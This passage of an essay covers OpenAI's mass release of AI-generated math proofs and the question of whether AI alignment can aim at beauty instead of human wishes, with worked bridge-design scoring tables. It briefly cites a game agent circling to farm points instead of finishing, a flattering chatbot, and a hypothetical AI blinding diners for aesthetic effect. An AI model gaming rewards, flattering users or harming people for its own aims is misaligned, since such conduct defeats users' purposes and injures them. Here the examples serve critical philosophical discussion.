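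Many of the results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, while Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* puts it at about a third. Such a check removes nearly all doubt about the steps, but it can't show that the code states the theorem mathematicians wanted to prove. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the code for the new results did so.

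Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the earlier Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a mathematician who worked through the paper would understand a different argument from the one the computer had checked.

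OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts within a day of publishing them because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. The company says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

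Independent checks have so far been piecemeal. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. So for the results without Lean proofs, it often isn't yet clear that there is a correct answer to understand.

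Some mathematicians did learn something immediately. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of first responses, Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. He found it in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Besides the two results, Sauer learned that his trick applies more widely than he had thought.

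Xiaolei Wu learned that almost all the major open problems in group theory, his own field, apparently had answers. He wasn't very surprised to read that one well-known conjecture was false, but he still didn't know why it was false and asked, "but how?" Henry Wilton expects it will take months to check and digest the proofs he cares about.

OpenAI's texts don't always help readers understand the results. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, Infobae reports. A mathematician writing in Information Age (*Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026) says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it also says that a disproof its model found in May has already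 inspired further work, though the company is not a neutral judge of that.

### A checked proof and an explained one

People who know only that a proof has been checked may not understand why its result is true. For example, the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n* × *n*, so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 4 × 4. A computer can verify a proof of this without anyone seeing why it holds. We can see why by arranging dots in a square, because each new odd number forms an L-shaped border along two sides of the previous square and makes the next one. Someone who sees this can also work out the sum of the first *n* even numbers. If we start with a row of two dots instead, the borders contain 4, 6 and 8 dots, and the shape is always a rectangle one dot longer than it is wide, so the sum is *n* × (*n* + 1).

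People can also produce proofs that nobody grasps as a whole. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, took tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine reports that no human had fully understood the proof when the company Axiom Math translated it into machine-checkable form, finding 96 minor errors. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, mentions the same proof in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) and argues that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that it may take a village of mathematicians to interpret an AI system's proofs. The comparison is fair, except that each mathematician behind the human proof wrote or studied some part and could explain it to the others. When a model that outsiders can't question has just produced a manuscript, no such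 group exists yet.

Someone who thinks technologies are valuable only as means can still prefer a proof that has been explained to one that has only been checked. An engineer who needs the theorem can rely on either, but ideas that people grasp are more likely to lead them to other theorems. And if understanding is good for its own sake, only the explained proof gives people that understanding.

People who think artefacts can be valuable for their own sake have more reason than others to prize a proof that nobody has understood. The first proof of a famous conjecture might matter for its place in history, as does the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. It is harder to call such a proof elegant, since elegance seems to lie in how the ideas fit together for a reader. If beauty needs a beholder, an unread proof is not yet beautiful, though someone may still read it.

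The difference matters most to those who place the value in what people do. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another signatory of the declaration, compares receiving a finished solution to being dropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*. But understanding an existing proof can also be an achievement. Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, describes how Constantin Kogler, a young researcher in Princeton, spent ten days with a colleague understanding and rewriting a proof that GPT-6 Astra had found. OpenAI then published its own proof of the same conjecture. Kogler put his paper online four hours later and says it is much better than OpenAI's.

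Working through a proof differs from finding one. Tao compares learning that a solution exists to hearing how a film ends, because nobody can then explore the problem quite as richly. Yet students have always learned mathematics mainly from proofs whose conclusions they already knew, and many understood them well enough to find new theorems. Bañuelos reports, however, that Youness Lamzouri, of the University of Lorraine, has seen amateurs use his method to get results they don't understand from AI models. Lamzouri now feels pressure to publish before somebody else does.

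## Whether alignment can answer to something other than human purposes

A student who asks an AI model for a proof gets what she wanted when the model provides it. She might have understood the theorem much better by struggling with it for a week. But to call the model badly aligned, we need a standard other than what she asked for. The standard could be what she would want on reflection, what is good for her, or understanding itself, whether or not anyone wants it.

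### Gabriel's six candidates

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system might align with. Suppose a town asks such a system for the cheapest possible bridge over its river. The system could follow:

- the town's *instructions*, in which case it might propose a rope and some planks
- its *expressed intentions*, so that the bridge at least carries cars
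- its *revealed preferences*, which the system infers from behaviour, for example from the drivers who go a mile out of their way to use the old stone bridge
- its *informed preferences*, meaning what the townspeople would want if they were rational and knew how cheap steel looks after twenty years
- its *interests*, such as fewer drownings and a shorter trip to hospital
- its *values*, meaning what the system morally ought to do as the town defines it, which might include sparing a marsh where herons nest

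Gabriel objects to each of the first five standards. Following instructions literally can defeat their purpose. A program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Intentions can be harmful. Behaviour is a poor guide to what people deserve, because those who have had little often learn to want little. Even a rational and well-informed person might decide to spend her life counting blades of grass. Interests are a better standard, but it may be in someone's interest to steal, and a list of interests can leave out the intrinsic value of the environment. Gabriel therefore favours values, which can combine the other standards and cover things that matter apart from their benefit to people.

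This seems to take alignment beyond human purposes, since the marsh could matter even if nobody in the town benefits from it. But Gabriel adds that in practice we can align a system only with some set of beliefs about value, "not with value itself". He thinks this may be good enough even if there are no objective values, because shared beliefs about good and bad help people cooperate.

It might seem to follow that no system can align with beauty as such, but it doesn't. A ship's captain steers by her beliefs about where the harbour is, since she has nothing else to steer by, yet she is trying to reach the harbour. If her chart is wrong, she wants to know. Similarly, a town that asks for a beautiful bridge has to rely on somebody's opinion of what is beautiful, but it can still want the opinion to be right. Gabriel's point concerns how we align a system on purpose, and it leaves open what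 we are trying to align it with. (The coal viaduct fits beauty, if it does, without anyone having had a belief about the matter.)

Mistaken beliefs about beauty are harder to detect than the captain's bad chart, because nothing exposes them the way running aground exposes the chart's errors. People can only check these beliefs by looking and arguing more, and the people doing so may be mistaken too.

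Where a purpose comes from is different from what it is about. Whenever people deliberately align a system, a human purpose is involved, because somebody chose the standard. But that purpose can be about something other than people, as when a woman leaves money to repair a cathedral roof because she cares about the cathedral. A proposal goes beyond human purposes if the system could still make a mistake when everyone has what they want, or would want after some thought. Otherwise, it refines those purposes.

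Gabriel's own proposal falls between the two. He thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, not to find the true moral theory and build it in. Such principles could protect the marsh for its own sake, but they would apply because people had endorsed them.

### Helliwell's case for some misalignment

In *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* (2024), the philosopher Alice Helliwell argues that an AI system could be misaligned with human taste as well as with human morality, and that misalignment with taste would sometimes be good. She starts from the usual definition of the alignment problem, which refers to human values in general. Humans value beauty, so the problem already includes it.

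In an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#14 Alice Helliwell*, she explains why an AI system's taste might diverge from ours. Old science fiction magazines often showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a creature from another planet would share human ideas of attractiveness. Helliwell thinks we have no more reason to expect an AI system to share them. Some image classifiers already rely more on texture than on shape, while people do the opposite. An AI system might learn that people love landscape paintings and conclude that they like green, when they actually like the trees. Or it might have a different threshold for boredom and produce nearly the same picture repeatedly, counting each tiny change as new.

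The evidence about texture concerns how programs sort pictures. Extending it to what they treat as good is a conjecture, and Helliwell presents it as one. She accepts that developers could remove such differences through training. She also agrees that today's systems probably experience nothing, but she mainly discusses a possible future system far more capable than people.

Helliwell's reason for wanting some misalignment draws on Martin Peterson, who argues that AI should align with some human values but not all, partly because people are often wrong about what is good. The history of art seems to offer many examples. The podcast's hosts mention Van Gogh and Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, which caused an uproar at its 1913 premiere. A composing machine that matched the audience's taste exactly would have left out the dissonance. Helliwell agrees that if AI always gave us what we think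 we want, we would miss the next Van Gogh, and she compares such AI to a chatbot that flatters its users.

She can't describe an entirely new aesthetic value because, by her own account, she wouldn't recognise it yet. Her nearest example is the weirdness of AI pictures with extra fingers or misplaced eyes. No human painter would make quite those mistakes, and some artists have deliberately pushed image generators to produce stranger pictures.

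One of the hosts suggests that Stravinsky may have shown listeners more of what they already valued in music, rather than introducing a new value. If so, a system fully aligned with their deeper values could have written the piece. Helliwell replies that a system that learns from behaviour would still miss values people haven't yet discovered in themselves, because those values don't show in their behaviour. This is a good reply to anyone who wants alignment with revealed preferences, but it is weaker against alignment with informed preferences, because the audience of 1913 might have come to love the piece after hearing it twenty times.

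A larger difficulty is that people go on disliking most of the art they dislike at first. A generator that departed from human taste at random would produce many bad works for every *Rite of Spring*. Misalignment is therefore valuable only if some other standard separates good departures from bad ones. If that standard is what people will eventually appreciate, Helliwell has refined human purposes by extending them into the future. She has gone beyond human purposes if the standard is beauty itself, because a masterpiece that nobody ever came to like would still be a success. Her argument is compatible with either reading, since she leaves open whether aesthetic values are out there to be discovered.

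### Arielli and the average viewer

Engineers who want a program to judge beauty have to give it examples of correct judgements, which they call the ground truth. For a photograph of a dog, the ground truth is the label "dog". Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, asks what the ground truth for beauty could be. The usual answer is people's ratings, and one widely used collection has more than 255,000 images rated by amateur photographers. But tastes differ, and one person's tastes change over time. One person may call a sunset lovely while another calls it kitsch, partly to distance themselves from people who find it lovely.

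Arielli thinks a system trained on average ratings will tend to produce "artificial kitsch". Training it on each user's own taste avoids the average, but each user might then get pictures that nobody else sees and that never challenge them. So he doubts that either kind of preference makes a good target.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested how image generators respond when a user wants a picture the average viewer would dislike. They had an AI model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for qualities that people normally mark down, such as blur, gloom or confused composition, and then had several generators make pictures from both versions. With one generator that developers had tuned to general taste, about 64% of the pictures made from rewritten captions fitted those captions no better than the pictures made from the original captions did.

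They also tested reward models, which score pictures while a generator is being trained. Given the two pictures, a reward model called HPSv3 picked the one that better fitted the rewritten caption only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. BLIP, a program that matches pictures to text and has had no training on preferences, was right 96.5% of the time. The correct answers came from another AI model, though its labels agreed well with those of human judges.

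HPSv3 scored Edvard Munch's *The Scream* at 5.23, while polished AI pictures often score between 10 and 15. Scoring programs like this one learn mostly from photographs and AI images, so the low score may reflect unfamiliarity with paintings more than a learned dislike of anguish. Guo and colleagues answer that generators trained on these scores will avoid such pictures whatever the cause. They want developers to put a user's explicit request above general taste. This would make image generators more useful to artists, but it would only replace the average person's purposes with the user's.

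Arielli also speculates that if AI systems had drives and aesthetic goals of their own, they might create forms of beauty too complex for people, such as music more intricate than Schoenberg's or novels denser than *Finnegans Wake*. People might get a simplified version, much as a chess program can play below its strength against a beginner. Such work would not depend on human purposes, since it could succeed even if no human ever liked it. But if beauty needs a beholder, the work would be beautiful only if the machines could appreciate it.

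### Critics of preference as the standard

Several philosophers reject the assumption, described by Li, that aligning a machine with people's preferences thereby aligns it with their values. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A program that designs bridges might then have to meet the standards of a good bridge engineer, who advises against an eyesore even if the client doesn't mind one. Those standards can mention beauty, but on this proposal their authority comes from agreement, which refines human purposes by making them shared and explicit.

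In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a workshop draft, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) raises a different objection to preferences. She imagines a man named Adam who always prefers to put himself first. Even if we corrected his logic and factual mistakes, he might remain a narcissist. So even idealised preferences don't reflect human values unless values already constrain them. Chang would align AI with people's best considered judgements about what is good, fair or even funny.

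She also thinks current AI design makes a basic mistake when it pursues something valuable through a proxy that isn't itself a value. Amazon wanted a program to find the best job applicants, so it had the program look for people similar to successful past employees. Most of those employees were men, so the program marked down applicants who had, for instance, captained a women's chess club. Chang proposes that machines should work directly with information about values. They would probably have to get that information from somebody's recorded judgements, so Gabriel's point about beliefs applies here too.

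Chang wants people to stay involved above all in hard choices. In her wider work, a choice is hard when the options are *on a par*, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal either. A town might have to choose, for example, between a slender arch and a richly carved stone bridge. If the two were exactly equal, giving the arch a slightly finer railing would make it the better option, yet most people would still find the choice just as hard. Chang thinks people should settle such cases themselves, and that their choices partly shape what they value afterwards. Her standard is therefore human judgement about what is good, rather than about what people happen to want.

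Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* examines a more general reason for doubt. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that if natural selection gave us our evaluative beliefs because they helped our ancestors survive, we have less reason to think them true. For example, one of the hosts of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast wonders whether people like certain landscapes for evolutionary reasons. If they do, our love of a wide green valley may reflect where our ancestors found food more than it reflects the valley's beauty. But such arguments also weaken every standard we might use instead, since we would have to choose it with the same minds. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach, which generally means giving rival moral views a share of influence instead of relying on one.

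### Positive alignment

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and fourteen colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems should remain safe but also actively support "human and ecological flourishing". Some of the group work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They say most work on alignment tries to keep AI from doing harm, and a system can be harmless without being much good to anyone. They compare the field to twentieth-century psychology, which learned a lot about mental illness before it paid much attention to what makes a life go well.

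A tutoring program could withhold the proof and offer the student a hint. If she had chosen that setting in September because she wanted to understand the subject, the program would be helping her keep to her own plan, even if she found it maddening the night before a deadline. Laukkonen and colleagues call this "consented guidance". They call it "technocratic imposition" if the developers made the choice for her. They insist that users and communities should be able to set a system's goals for themselves, including the goal of simply following instructions.

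Positive alignment therefore mostly refines human purposes, by letting people's long-term goals override their passing wishes when they have asked for this. The definition's reference to ecology may go further, but it then seems to conflict with respect for users' own goals, because wildlife doesn't set goals for AI systems. If every user in the town wants to drain the marsh, respecting their goals would mean helping them, while supporting ecological flourishing would mean protecting the marsh.

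It is also unclear how much the proposal would do for beauty. In the research it draws on, flourishing includes health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships. Beauty could contribute to several of these, but it is not itself on the list. The proposal is therefore close to the view of Sidgwick, who valued beauty only for what it does for human lives.

### Three bridges

The standards are easier to compare when applied to the same options. Suppose the town has three designs. One is a plain steel girder bridge with four lanes. Another is a suspension bridge with gilded towers, which people adored when they saw the model. The last is a very thin concrete arch that most residents find cold. Each gets a score out of ten for usefulness and another for how much residents like it. We also assume, for the sake of argument, that beauty has a true measure and that somebody has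 read it correctly.

| Design | Usefulness | Residents' liking | Beauty (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girder | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Towers | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Arch | 5 | 3 | 9 |

A system that considers only usefulness picks the girder, one that considers only what residents like picks the towers, and one that considers only beauty picks the arch. If the town cares about all three, the result depends on how much weight each gets.

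| Weight on usefulness / liking / beauty | Girder | Towers | Arch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 5.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 | Towers |
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 7.0 | 6.4 | 5.4 | Girder |
| 20% / 20% / 60% | 4.6 | 6.0 | 7.0 | Arch |
| 50% / 0% / 50% | 6.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 | Arch |

The girder wins if usefulness gets more than half the weight, and the arch wins if beauty gets more than about 47%, with the other two considerations sharing the rest equally in each case. Between those points the towers win, but only because residents like them. If liking gets no weight, the towers don't win at any balance of usefulness and beauty.

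The town can't derive the weights from the scores. Even someone who is certain that the arch is a nine for beauty has to decide how much beauty matters compared with a second lane for ambulances. The result also depends on the arch's beauty score, which nobody can check. With 60% of the weight on beauty, the arch beats the towers 7.0 to 6.0, but if its true beauty score were seven instead of nine, it would lose 5.8 to 6.0. Chang might add that the towers and the arch could be on a par, in which case a table that always produces a winner is misleading.

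Now suppose we replace the residents' first impressions with what they would think after living near each bridge for ten years. The gilding has come to look silly, so the towers' score for liking drops from nine to six. People have grown fond of the arch, so its score rises from three to eight. With equal weights, the arch now wins by 7.3 to 5.7. A system that considered only these informed preferences would also pick the arch, by eight to six, without anyone measuring beauty.

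So we can often use informed liking in place of a measure of beauty. The two standards differ only if people never come to like the arch, however long they live beside it. A town that would still want the arch in that case is aiming at beauty, not at anyone's enjoyment of it.

### A standard nobody agreed to

Residents who dislike the arch can complain that they have to pay for it and look at it every day, though they never agreed that it was a nine. Gabriel has the same worry about AI in general, that some people will impose their values on others.

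The complaint is about authority, and it can be fair even if the arch really is beautiful. A doctor may be correct that her patient should stop smoking and still have no right to lock up his cigarettes. Disagreement about beauty doesn't show that no judgment of it can be correct, but a correct judgment isn't enough to justify building the arch.

One reply is that people can consent to a standard without liking everything it selects. The town could vote to hold a competition and let a jury, or an AI system, choose the most beautiful design, knowing that residents may not like the winner at first. The residents would then have chosen the fourth set of weights themselves, which gives no weight to whether people like the design. Their purpose would be to get a beautiful bridge, and the system could fail at this even if everyone was pleased with the result.

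Even if today's residents consent to a bridge that will last a century, most of the people who will use it have no say. In 1887 a group of well-known artists and writers protested against the Eiffel Tower, and few Parisians would now want to take it down. A council could reasonably give some weight to later generations. But it can't ask them, and anyone who wants to overrule the public can claim that its grandchildren will be grateful. That is a good reason to require a vote even when someone confidently predicts that later generations will approve.

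### When a score replaces the good

No town has a true measure of beauty, so a real system would use a measurable substitute. Suppose the council trains a program on online ratings, and it scores the girder four for beauty, the towers eight and the arch two. The council cares a great deal about beauty, so it gives this score 60% of the weight. The towers now win with 7.8, against 5.2 for the girder and 2.8 for the arch. The council believes it has put beauty first, but the online ratings measure popularity, which its other scores already included.

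A poor stand-in is easier to correct when the aim is to satisfy a purpose. If a program recommends the wrong kind of pump, the farmer notices that his field is dry. But residents who get the towers will probably be delighted, at least for a few years, so nobody has a reason to look for the mistake.

Value capture, Nguyen's term, can make this worse. It happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts to pursue that version instead. For example, a man buys a fitness tracker to get healthier and ends up staying up late to reach ten thousand steps. Value capture changes what people care about, rather than just making them fail to achieve it as a bad stand-in does.

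If every council used the same beauty score, engineers would learn which curves score well, and students would learn from the engineers. After thirty years, nobody might notice what the score omitted. Arielli observes that musicians already write tracks to suit streaming platforms. He is not too gloomy about this, because artists have always worked under constraints, and some people may experiment more freely in front of a machine than in front of other people.

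The town can reduce the danger by relying less on the score. Gabriel describes proposals for AI systems that treat a top tier of good outcomes as equally acceptable instead of always pursuing the highest score. A program like this could reject the worst designs and leave residents to argue about the rest, which would also fit Chang's view that people should make the hard choices. But the program would still reject the arch if it had scored it two, so the town would also need someone with the standing to say that the program was wrong.

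### When beauty costs people something

A system devoted to beauty might also treat people badly. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Helliwell describes restaurants that serve dinner in the dark, where some diners notice flavours they would normally miss. She imagines an AI system that learns people value this and, looking for a creative improvement, permanently damages their eyesight so that they experience everything differently. Helliwell grants that this might be creative and even have some aesthetic value, but it would plainly be wrong. She takes the case to show that aesthetic and ethical questions can't always be kept apart, and she wants AI to stay aligned with human values when people could get hurt.

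The example shows that beauty isn't the only thing that counts, but hardly anyone thinks it is. Something that matters for its own sake may matter a lot or only a little. Even Moore, who thought a beautiful world would be good if no one ever saw it, put effects on conscious beings first in any real choice.

But the planners would be wrong to protect people only by giving them more weight in the total. Suppose the town can build the arch only by demolishing eleven houses whose owners refuse to leave. With 60% of the weight on beauty, the arch scores 7.0 and the towers 6.0. If the planners deduct half a point for the houses, the arch still wins by 6.5 to 6.0. Gabriel describes rights as claims that resist this sort of adding up. If the owners have a right to stay, the planners should remove the arch from the list before comparing scores, and the towers win. If the owners freely agree to sell,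 the arch can go back on the list.

Under limits of this kind, a system can use beauty to choose among permissible options, but not to determine which options are permissible. Such limits are easier to state than to build because, as Gabriel warns, it may be difficult to guarantee that a system trained to maximise a reward will respect rights.

Many conflicts between beauty and human wishes don't involve anyone's rights. For example, the council might want to hang advertising hoardings on the finished arch to pay for a playground. A system aligned with beauty could show the council a drawing of the result and suggest other ways to raise the money. If the council still wanted the hoardings, the decision would be the council's, even though the hoardings would make the bridge uglier.
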